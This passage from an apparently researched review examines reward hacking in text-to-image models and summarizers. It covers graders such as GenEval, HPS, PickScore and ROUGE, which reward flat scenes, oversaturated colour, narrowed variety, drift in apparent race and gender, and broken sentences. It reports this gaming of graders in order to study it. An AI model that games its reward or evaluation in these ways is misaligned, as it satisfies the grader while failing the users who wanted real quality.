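UnifiedReward is itself a learned grader with its own blind spots, so human judgements carry more weight. In Wang and colleagues' user study, which found mostly ties on text accuracy, 21 participants each saw 20 randomly chosen sets of four images, one from each model in the table above. For each set, they also picked a winner on prompt match and on general quality, or called a tie among the three trained models, giving 420 votes per question.

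| Model (text score) | Wins on prompt match | Wins on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.58) | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| GDRO (0.87) | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.87) | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO (0.95) | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie | 13.8% | 7.1% |

A GDRO model and a Flow-GRPO model had the same text score of 0.87, but voters chose the GDRO image for quality almost twice as often. The size of that gap is uncertain because two of the four images came from Flow-GRPO and probably split the votes of people who liked that look. Together, the two Flow-GRPO images won 26% of the quality votes, still behind the untrained original's 33%. They won 26.4% of the votes for prompt match, about the same as the original. The votes are therefore good evidence that quality fell, but weaker evidence that people saw a worse match to the prompt.

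Nobody voted on the GenEval images, so the evidence that they became flat drawings comes only from the pictures Wang and colleagues print and the UnifiedReward scores. Both tasks also used only one base model.

### A corrected score and its constants

Wang and colleagues combine the task score and the quality ratings into a single "corrected score":

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r\,(\hat{u} - 3) + 0.2$$

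Here $r$ is the task score and $\hat{u}$ is an average of UnifiedReward ratings. The average includes all three ratings for the text task but leaves out prompt match for GenEval, because that rating rises as the hacking gets worse.

For the original model on GenEval, $\hat{u}$ is the average of 3.6191 and 3.2376, or 3.4284, and the corrected score is 0.6178 × 0.4284 + 0.2 = 0.4646. For Flow-GRPO at step 920, $\hat{u}$ is 3.2958, and the corrected score is 0.8934 × 0.2958 + 0.2 = 0.4642. The GenEval score rose by 0.28, but the corrected score fell by 0.0004.

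That near-exact cancellation depends on the number 3. Wang and colleagues chose it because $\hat{u}$ mostly falls between 3 and 4, and they added 0.2 to make the charts easier to draw. The 0.2 doesn't affect which model comes out ahead, but the 3 does:

| Number subtracted from $\hat{u}$ | Before training | After step 920 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the bottom of the scale) | 1.700 | 2.251 | Large gain |
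| 2.9 | 0.526 | 0.554 | Small gain |
| 3 | 0.4646 | 0.4642 | No change |
| 3.1 | 0.403 | 0.375 | Loss |

The break-even value is about 2.9985. Subtracting a larger constant makes a given drop in the ratings proportionally larger, so the choice of constant sets how much correct objects count relative to good-looking pictures, and nothing in the data determines that balance. Leaving out the prompt-match rating matters just as much, because it determines whether the corrected score rises. With all three ratings included, as in the text task, the score would rise from 0.438 to 0.509. There is still a good argument for the omission, since the prompt-match rating cannot register lost detail.

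On the text task, the most heavily hacked model has a higher corrected score (0.481) than the original (0.449), although people picked the original for quality about four times as often. That ranking may be reasonable, because the original's lettering was much worse and someone printing signs might accept lower quality in exchange for better lettering. But the corrected score isn't enough to determine whether a model improved overall. The separate ratings are more informative because they show that the models got better at what the grader checked and worse at style and coherence.

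### Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues, who devised Flow-GRPO, are more optimistic about it. They compared runs with and without a KL penalty on a different model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and measured image quality on DrawBench, a varied set of prompts unrelated to GenEval.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | DeQA | Aesthetic | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
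| Original | 0.63 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| Trained without penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| Trained with penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 3.51 |

DeQA rates visible damage such as distortion and ruined texture, and ImageReward predicts which images people prefer. Without the penalty, all four quality measures fell on prompts unrelated to counting or positions, so the training had damaged the model's drawing in general. With the penalty, two measures rose and two dipped slightly.

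The penalised model also scored higher on new material. On 20 kinds of object that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training, its GenEval score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. On T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relationships, its score for placing objects in two dimensions rose from 0.29 to 0.54. Texture fell slightly, the only decline among the benchmark's seven categories.

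These results suggest that the higher score didn't require worse pictures. The model could reach 0.95 with its image quality mostly intact, and the penalty steered training towards that outcome. Liu and colleagues also report that the penalty is not the same as stopping early, since the penalised model reached the same score after longer training. Gao and colleagues had found the penalty and early stopping much more alike in language models.

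A penalty can also preserve qualities that can't be seen in a single image, such as variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty, image quality held up, but different random seeds produced nearly identical pictures in a single style. With the penalty, the pictures remained varied.

Wang and colleagues' flat drawings don't necessarily contradict any of this. They used a different base model, and they report the group size, batch size and learning rate for their Flow-GRPO runs but not the strength of the KL penalty. The drawings may show what Flow-GRPO does when that penalty is weak or absent.

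Choosing the penalty's strength is also difficult. GDRO has a similar setting, and in the text task, lowering it from 12 to 6 brought the score to about 0.85 within 100 steps but filled the images with stripes and other damage. On GenEval, 6 worked better than 12, and 4 caused a collapse. A developer who looked only at the task score would have chosen the damaged text model, so tuning the penalty requires a held-out measure of quality. Liu and colleagues used four such measures, all automatic. They also acknowledge that reward hacking still occurs occasionally on some prompts, even with the penalty.

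### Richer pictures can lose marks

Short prompts can also make scorers penalize detail, not just ignore it. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025, separate from the Pareto frontiers paper), Ba, Zhang and colleagues had language models expand short prompts, generated images from the expanded versions, and scored those images against the original short prompts. CLIP, PickScore and two other scorers tended to rate the richer images lower than plain images made from the short prompts.

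The paper's explanation divides the information in an image $v$ into a part it shares with the prompt $t$ and a part it adds:

$$I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v \mid t)$$

It then approximates the CLIP score as

$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\, I(v)}}$$

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and two images both convey all of it. A plain image with 1 extra unit scores 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89. A detailed image with 12 extra units scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. Both are completely faithful to the prompt, but the detailed one scores lower because it contains more information that the prompt didn't mention. A better image may also share more information with the prompt, but the score still falls if the image's total information grows more than twice as fast, in percentage terms, as the shared part.

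The formula is more an analogy than a description, because CLIP compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure information. A training experiment gives the idea some support. When Ba and colleagues trained a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to maximise its CLIP score, its aesthetic rating fell from 6.29 to 5.18, and a JPEG-based measure of visual information fell from 313 to 280. They then trained on their own scorer, designed to give the maximum score once an image contains what the prompt mentions, so that further detail wouldn't lower the score. The aesthetic rating stayed at 6.29 and the information measure rose to 321.

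However, a higher information score does not necessarily mean a better picture. In the same table, the untrained FLUX.1-dev has an aesthetic rating of 6.44 but scores only 271 for information, lower than the model that CLIP training had ruined.

The bias against detail is also weaker than the paper's summary implies. In a separate test on pairs of images, PickScore scored the image from the expanded prompt higher 75% of the time, ImageReward 58% and CLIP 53%, which is close to chance. The test relied on the assumption that the image from the expanded prompt was always better. It also compared images from newer generators with images from older ones, which may have helped the richer images for reasons unrelated to detail.

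This kind of bias could have contributed to the rise in prompt match in Wang and colleagues' GenEval runs. Any contribution was probably small, since Flow-GRPO's plainer pictures beat GDRO's more detailed ones by only 0.008 at equal GenEval scores.

### Good pictures that the old detector fails

GenEval's detector also makes mistakes about the objects themselves, which affects how much of a gain is real. Kamath and colleagues generated images for all 553 prompts with eight models released over about three years. They used the original prompts and, where a model supported them, longer rewrites. Three people judged each image, for 23,226 judgements in total.

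| Model | Detector, short prompts | People, short prompts | Detector, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The detector slightly overscored the oldest model and fails many correct images from the newer ones. It was trained on ordinary photographs, and the rules applied to its output are rigid. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail because the two objects overlap too much. Training an image model on that rule would favour objects spaced apart, so a position check could make scenes less natural even though it doesn't grade naturalness.

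In the row for FLUX.1-dev, the model Wang and colleagues trained, people accepted about 10 percentage points more images than the detector did. If the gap was similar on Wang and colleagues' test prompts, roughly 10 of the 28 points that Flow-GRPO gained could have come from drawing objects in a way the detector recognises, with no improvement that a person would see. The rest would be a real gain in following the prompt.

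Rewriting the GenEval prompts, without any training, raised FLUX.1-dev's human-judged score from 73% to 95%. Many of the model's failures evidently occurred because the prompts were very short, and a developer could have fixed most of them by writing longer ones.

Kamath and colleagues also asked annotators whether the objects in each image were well formed, to keep the annotators from confusing quality with correctness. They did not analyse the answers, so this large human study of GenEval images contains no findings about the qualities that GenEval leaves out.

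Their replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 harder prompts, each with between 3 and 10 "atoms", meaning objects, attributes, counts or relations. A model that answers questions about images checks each atom separately, and the main score for an image is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the right answers:

$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i)\right)^{1/N}$$

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.62, against 0.70 for an ordinary average, so one missing atom lowers the score more. This method tracked human judgement better than the alternatives Kamath and colleagues tried. At the end of 2025, people judged only 36% of the best model's images fully correct. *EPIC* has already raised one model's score from 34% to 71% without any training, by checking each image against the prompt and editing or redrawing it until it passes.

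GenEval 2 corrects how GenEval grades what the prompt states. Its prompts still come from templates, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", and every question is about a stated atom, so by design a blank background does not lower the score. The score is also continuous, while GenEval's was pass or fail. If plain backgrounds make the checking model even slightly more confident, a model trained on this score could drift further in unstated qualities, by the argument about small advantages in the previous section.

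Developers still use the original GenEval. *PromptRL* (2026) reports a score of 0.97 as the state of the art. At that level, a further point is more likely to reflect the detector's biases than better pictures. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) keeps the original detector but also checks every test image with four yes-or-no questions about visual styles that the prompt did not request.

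## What learned image scorers reward when the prompt is silent

Unlike GenEval's detector, PickScore and similar scorers also grade qualities the prompt doesn't specify. Which of those qualities they reward depends on how they learned from human choices.

### Learning from pairs of pictures

To build PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023) ran a web app in which anyone could type a prompt and see two images. The user picked one or declared a tie, and the app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. PickScore was trained on 583,747 of these judgements, covering 37,523 prompts by 4,375 people.

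PickScore has the same structure as CLIP. One network turns the prompt *c* into a list of numbers, another turns the image *x* into a list of the same length, and the score is their inner product times a learned constant *T*:

$$s(c,x) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

For two images with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the predicted probability that the user picks the first is

$$\hat{p}_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

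Training adjusts both networks to bring this prediction closer to the user's choice, with a tie counting as 0.5. If the scores differ by 1, the predicted split is 73 to 27.

Both images come from the same prompt, and the app records which one won but not why. If both show a bench, the bench cannot explain the choice. Training then raises the score for whatever else the winners tend to have, such as warm light or strong colour. Some of this applies to every prompt. Splitting $E_{\text{text}}(c)$ into its average over all prompts, $m$, and a remainder, $d_c$, gives

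$$s(c,x) = T\, m\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x) + T\, d_c\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the prompt. If vivid colour increases it, vivid colour will tend to raise a picture's score whether the picture shows a bench, a funeral or a bowl of soup.

Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that a user's idea may be incomplete and the prompt "may lack details". On new prompts, PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, with half credit when either the prediction or the choice was a tie. Friends and colleagues of the researchers, who saw the prompts but hadn't written them, scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. Much of what the users wanted was evidently not in their prompts. Where PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often gave the higher score to the prettier image, sometimes even when that image followed the prompt less closely.

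HPS (Human Preference Score) is also a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human choices. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues report in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) that the people who ranked images for the second version of HPS put image quality ahead of how well the image matched the prompt. The Aesthetic Score, another common grader, doesn't take the prompt as input.

### The same generator trained on different scorers

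*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro separately on each of several rewards and compared the resulting pictures to find each reward's biases. It used versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained for about 3,000 steps.

| Reward | What it grades | Typical pictures after training |
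|---|---|---|
| HPS | Predicted human preference | Vivid backgrounds, saturated and unrealistic colour |
| Grounding DINO | An object detector's findings | Simple scenes with the object in the centre |
| ORM | A fine-tuned language model's verdict on prompt match | Simple scenes with the object in the centre |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | Both | More balanced scores, but still saturated |

Training on each reward raised its own score and those of similar graders. Training on HPS also raised the Aesthetic Score but lowered measures of whether the right objects were in the right places. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved object scores but lowered preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. No reward consistently raised the scores of three broader graders, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward. Hong and colleagues show only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its measures collapsed soon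 afterwards.

The bare scenes resemble the flat drawings that Wang and colleagues got by training a different model on GenEval. Training with a scorer that rates the whole image avoids this emptiness, but the images take on the style that the scorer rewards.

The pictures also had structural artifacts under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues tested whether common scorers could detect such flaws. In each of 202 pairs, both images had the same prompt, and people had labelled one clean and the other flawed. A scorer earned 1 point for giving the clean image the higher score and 0.5 for a tie.

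| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |

With 202 pairs, chance alone moves a result by about 3.5 percentage points either way, so HPS did no better than guessing. The Aesthetic Score did worse than guessing, usually scoring the flawed image higher. In one pair, for "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290.

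The accuracy column doesn't show how differently HPS and Grounding DINO behave. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, but when its scores differed, it scored the clean image higher 78% of the time. A tie doesn't push a model towards either image during training. HPS never tied, and in 94 of 202 cases its score would have pushed a model towards the flawed image.

### ArtifactReward

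Hong and colleagues' remedy is an additional reward that grades only artifacts. They show an image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and ask whether it contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\log p_{\text{yes}}-\log p_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the model's probabilities for the two answers. With 0.2 for yes and 0.6 for no, the image earns 0.75.

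The researchers trained no weights for this reward. They started with the question "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?", which was itself underspecified because it left the model to decide what counts as an artifact. They then improved the wording automatically on about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model examined errors made with the current wording and proposed revisions, and the procedure kept the versions that best fitted the labels. One resulting prompt names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

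ArtifactReward reached 80% accuracy on the 202 pairs. The paper describes no separate test set, so that figure may partly reflect tuning on the same images. The training results are better evidence. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of the earlier rewards and had GPT-4o rate the trained models' images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some world knowledge.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
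|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
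| HPS + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Realism scores rose in every setting. Aesthetics scores fell wherever HPS was part of the reward, and slightly for the larger ORM model. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour, which suggests that GPT-4o, too, had been scoring saturated images higher on aesthetics.

Training the larger model on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47 while raising aesthetics by 0.10. The same reward improved both in the smaller model, which started much lower and probably had room to improve in every respect, as in Ba and colleagues' account of models far from their Pareto frontier.

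Training may not have changed the artifacts. Hong and colleagues treat them as reward hacking, but they also report that ArtifactReward scores did not rise meaningfully during training on any of the other rewards. That is consistent with Janus-Pro drawing bent rackets from the start and training failing to correct them. People labelled the pairs, but nobody counted artifacts before and after training, and all the benchmark scores came from language models or other automatic graders.

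### Saturated colour

Colour is easier to isolate than anatomy, because software can alter a picture's saturation without changing anything else. *Guidance Matters* (2026) did this with 20 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. HPS scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20 photographs, as did ImageReward scores. In a similar test, *Too Vivid to Be Real?* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and the newer HPSv3 all gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions of real photographs.

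Developers can produce the same effect without any training, by changing a setting called the guidance scale. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and once without, $\epsilon_\varnothing$, then combines the two:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\varnothing + \omega\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

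A larger guidance scale ω makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but often makes its colours and contrast too strong. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", raising ω from 5.5 to 20 increased the HPS score from 31.5 to 32.6, although the image had begun to deteriorate.

This matters for research because many proposed improvements to guidance also make it stronger. *Guidance Matters* estimates how strong each method's guidance really is by measuring the part of its noise prediction that points in the direction $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing$. It then compares the method with ordinary guidance at that strength. These are the win rates on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with HPS as the judge:

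| Method | Against ordinary guidance at its usual strength | At matched strength |
|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 90% | 74% |
| SAG | 75% | 59% |
| TDG | 62% | 48% |
| APG | 20% | 20% |

The researchers designed TDG to show how easily a method could score well without improving anything, and its advantage disappears at matched strength. Z-Sampling keeps a smaller advantage, so its gain looks real but overstated. APG, which was designed to remove over-saturation, wins 56% of comparisons on the Aesthetic Score, the one grader in the study that didn't generally favour strong guidance. But it loses badly on HPS, so a developer who selected methods by HPS would have discarded it even though it fixed the colours.

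No people rated the images in *Guidance Matters*. Its experiments establish that scores rise with saturation, but they leave open whether viewers would mind.

### Perhaps people like vivid pictures

Viewers may well prefer saturated images. In Kirstain and colleagues' data, users usually picked images made at a guidance scale of 9 over those made at 3. They also tended to prefer strongly guided images that did worse on FID, a measure of how closely a set of images resembles real photographs. *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* reviews similar findings from psychology, in which Western adults preferred more saturated colours and viewers liked slightly more colourful versions of digital images better than the originals. If so, a scorer trained on human choices is right to reward saturation, and a developer who removes that preference is imposing a minority taste.

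The reviewed studies found that people like saturated colour provided it isn't "too vivid". Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2024), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, discuss a model in which perceived quality is a weighted sum of colourfulness and naturalness. As saturation increases, colourfulness keeps rising but naturalness eventually falls, so quality should peak and then decline. They also propose that the best saturation level is higher for pleasant scenes than for unpleasant ones.

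The scores of a scorer that had learned this taste would therefore also peak as guidance increased. But HPS scores for Stable Diffusion XL generally kept rising up to a guidance scale of 20, more than twice the scale that Kirstain and colleagues' users preferred over a scale of 3. A plausible explanation, like the one Gao and colleagues gave for language models, is that the scorer is rating images unlike those it was trained on.

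The wording of the request also helps separate taste from error. When prompted for a realistic style, most of the generators that Fang and colleagues examined produced images with more saturation and contrast than real photographs. If a user asks for realism, this is an error, even if people generally like bright colours. Three trained annotators rated each of 6,690 such images on colour realism and related properties. The average correlation between annotators exceeded 0.85, so people can evidently agree on whether colours look real, even if their preferences differ.

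Fang and colleagues used this distinction to build a scorer for colour alone. Each group of seven training images contains a real photograph and six pictures generated from its caption with increasingly strong guidance. The scorer learns to rank the photograph first and the most strongly guided picture last. This ordering suits realistic photographs but would be wrong for a carnival poster.

For prompts that request realism, over-saturation makes the output worse. For "a photo of a bench", the evidence shows only that the colours changed. None of these studies reports a direct test, which would involve showing people the same recoloured photographs, asking which version they prefer, and finding the saturation at which their choices and the HPS score diverge.

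### Variety across pictures

A model trained on a preference scorer may converge on a narrow range of high-scoring images, where each picture can look excellent but be nearly the same as everyone else's. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this preference mode collapse in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. They trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS with two similar reinforcement-learning methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, for 300 steps each.

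The 3,200 prompts written to measure variety are divided equally between faces, art styles, layouts and tones. Face similarity is the average similarity between all pairs of generated faces, according to a face-recognition model. Style coverage estimates what fraction of a collection of real paintings the generated styles match. Layout variety measures how much object positions differ between images from the same prompt. Tonal variety is the spread of saturation, brightness and contrast.

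| Model | HPS | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO with corrected HPS | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

The model with the highest HPS score has the least variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost about three quarters of the original model's style coverage.

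Twenty human evaluators compared five models on 80 sets of images and chose the model whose images best reflected the requested diversity without repetition. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. For style, they chose the original 18.2% of the time and Flow-GRPO 8.6%. The evaluators were asked about variety, so their votes don't measure how much an ordinary user would care about it.

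Many of these prompts did specify a style, such as a named art style or black and white, but the trained models returned the same glossy look anyway. These outputs are worse because the scorer's general preference overrode a stated requirement. The layout prompts are closer to being underspecified, since "three sandwiches arranged on a large white table" leaves the arrangement open. For those prompts, the evidence of lost variety is the automatic measure.

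Chen and colleagues trace the problem to biases in the scorer. In one example, an image for a minimalist prompt came out oily and overworked but still scored highly. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt that the scorer saw lowered the score of such glossy images. The researchers replaced hand-picked words with a learned list of numbers, *b*, which shifts the prompt's representation $e$ in two opposite directions and then extrapolates:

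$$\tilde{e} = e_- + \omega\,(e_+ - e_-), \qquad e_\pm = \text{normalize}(e \pm b)$$

Here ω is a fixed strength of 1.5, unrelated to the generator's guidance scale. Ignoring normalisation, this simplifies to $\tilde{e} = e + 2b$. The correction therefore adds $2b \cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$ to the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt.

With the correction, DanceGRPO's variety returned to about the original model's level or better, but the HPS gain shrank from 0.051 to 0.009. Much of the uncorrected gain may therefore have come from the glossy look. Alternatively, the correction may restrain training. Chen and colleagues choose *b* to raise the scores of images from the untrained generator, so it may keep the model near its starting point, much as the KL penalty did in Liu and colleagues' PickScore runs.

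### Apparent race and gender

The prompt "Photo of a doctor working in a hospital" doesn't specify the doctor's race or gender. Abdel Magid and colleagues examined whether maximising a preference score changes the race or gender shown in the image. They adjusted only the random noise that the generator starts from, for 100 steps, and kept its weights fixed. They tested three fast generators with prompts for 15 occupations.

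They needed starting pictures of different people from the same neutral prompt, so they first searched for noise that would produce, for example, an Asian female doctor without the prompt mentioning race or gender. After maximising each score, they compared every picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender, and assigned it to the closest group. Of the 1,800 starting pictures, 147 were classified as Asian, 461 as Black, 78 as Latino and 1,114 as White. The table gives the share of each group classified as White after maximisation.

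| Score maximised | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93% | 86% | 89% | 99% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 81% | 64% | 97% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 87% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 78% |
| Aesthetic Score | 16% | 6% | 39% | 64% |
| Fine detail only (baseline) | 15% | 10% | 33% | 90% |

The baseline rewards fine detail in the image and uses no training data. It shows that some drift occurs whatever the objective, but HPS and ImageReward cause far more. When the researchers minimised those two scores instead, most pictures of Black people stayed in that group. Maximising ImageReward also changed apparent gender, turning more than 39% of the pictures classified as female into ones classified as male.

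CLIP did the classifying, and HPS is built on CLIP, so optimising for HPS might have altered the features CLIP responds to without making the person look different to a human. That probably doesn't explain the main result, since PickScore is also built on CLIP and caused little of this drift, while ImageReward is built on a different model and caused a great deal.

PickScore had a different bias. Maximising it on prompts for full-body photos of people with everyday objects increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The prompts did not mention clothing.

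Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of images that differed mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". For occupations, the gap between scores for men and women tended to follow the share of women in that job in US labour statistics. Scorers trained on people's image choices can also pick up who usually appears in those images.

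Nobody rated the quality of these pictures, and a portrait of a White doctor is no worse as a picture than one of a Black doctor, so for a single request the output has changed without getting worse. The change does harm when someone enhances an existing portrait and gets a different person back, or when a developer applies the same score to thousands of requests and nearly all the doctors come out White.

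## Summarization: purpose, length and readability left open

The request "summarize this article" leaves open who will read the summary, how long it should be, which facts matter and how well the text should flow. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers trained summarizers on several kinds of grader, from a formula that counts shared words to reward models built on human judgements. These experiments are old but unusually informative because people rated the results, often scoring each quality separately.

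### Which facts matter

*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) called summarization "underconstrained" because the importance of a fact depends on what readers expect and already know. The researchers tested this on 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news stories with short human-written summaries. Five people summarized each article and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. In one version of the task, they covered whatever they considered most important, and in the other, their summaries had to answer three questions about the article. For a story about a failed auction of the letters from Yankee Stadium, the questions were when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when they had gone up on the stadium.

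| Sentences per article highlighted by | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least two | 1.70 | 2.40 |
| At least three | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| At least four | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| All five | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The articles averaged about 17 sentences. Without questions, a majority agreed on less than one sentence per article, or about 12% of the sentences that anyone highlighted. With questions, that share rose to 31%. The experiment may overstate disagreement about facts, because two people can highlight different sentences that contain the same fact. Some of the extra agreement with questions is almost automatic, since the questions point to particular sentences. But a user who explains what a summary is for narrows the task in the same way.

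The human-written summaries in CNN/Daily Mail began as the "highlights" that news sites publish with a story. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, looked at 20 cases in which people strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its highlights. In 13 of them, the highlights omitted a key point, often because their writers could assume that readers had seen the headline. Such highlights work well only alongside a headline, and a model that learns to imitate them learns to make the same omission.

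### Counting shared words

The usual automatic grader for summaries was ROUGE, which compares a summary with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts the words they share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Dividing the matches by the length of the summary gives precision, $P$, and dividing them by the length of the reference gives recall, $R$. The score is usually a combination of the two:

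$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the reference is "The council closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks." A readable summary might be "Engineers found cracks, so the town shut its old bridge." A disjointed one might be "The council closed the. Old bridge after. Found cracks. The."

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Disjointed | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

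All three texts have ten words, so precision, recall and $F_1$ are equal. The readable summary shares six words with the reference, so it scores 6/10. It gets no credit for "shut", although it means the same as "closed". It also puts the cause before the effect, so only three of its six shared words are in the right order for ROUGE-L. The disjointed summary matches on nine words, and its misplaced full stops don't lower its score because ROUGE ignores punctuation.

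Kryściński and colleagues also had people rate summaries from 13 systems on four qualities. Across all the systems, the correlation between a summary's ROUGE score and any of these ratings was at most 0.08. Using ten references instead of one mostly made the correlation weaker, even though more references allow for more ways of wording the same facts.

### Training on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained one network in three ways. The supervised version learned to predict each next word of the reference summaries. A second version started from the supervised one and used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, it produced one summary by random sampling and another by always taking the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other one, and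 less likely if it scored lower. The third version combined this reward with the supervised objective.

Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

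The model trained only on ROUGE had the highest scores on both ROUGE measures and the lowest ratings from people. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken sentences near the end. Its summary about the racing driver Jenson Button included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the supervised model's scored 41.6 and the combined model's scored 44.0. The other two summaries were easier to read, though both contained false statements.

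Combined training kept only about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L but earned the best ratings for readability and relevance. The supervised objective probably helped much as a KL penalty does, by keeping the output close to human-written text. The combined model therefore did improve, but a developer choosing among the three models by ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L would have rejected it.

A reader of the paper's abstract could easily miss this. The abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 for "our model" and adds that people found its summaries better. The model trained only on ROUGE got that score, but the favourable human ratings were for the combined model, which scored 39.87. The body of the paper explains the difference.

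The choice of ROUGE measure also affected length. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### Four qualities rated separately

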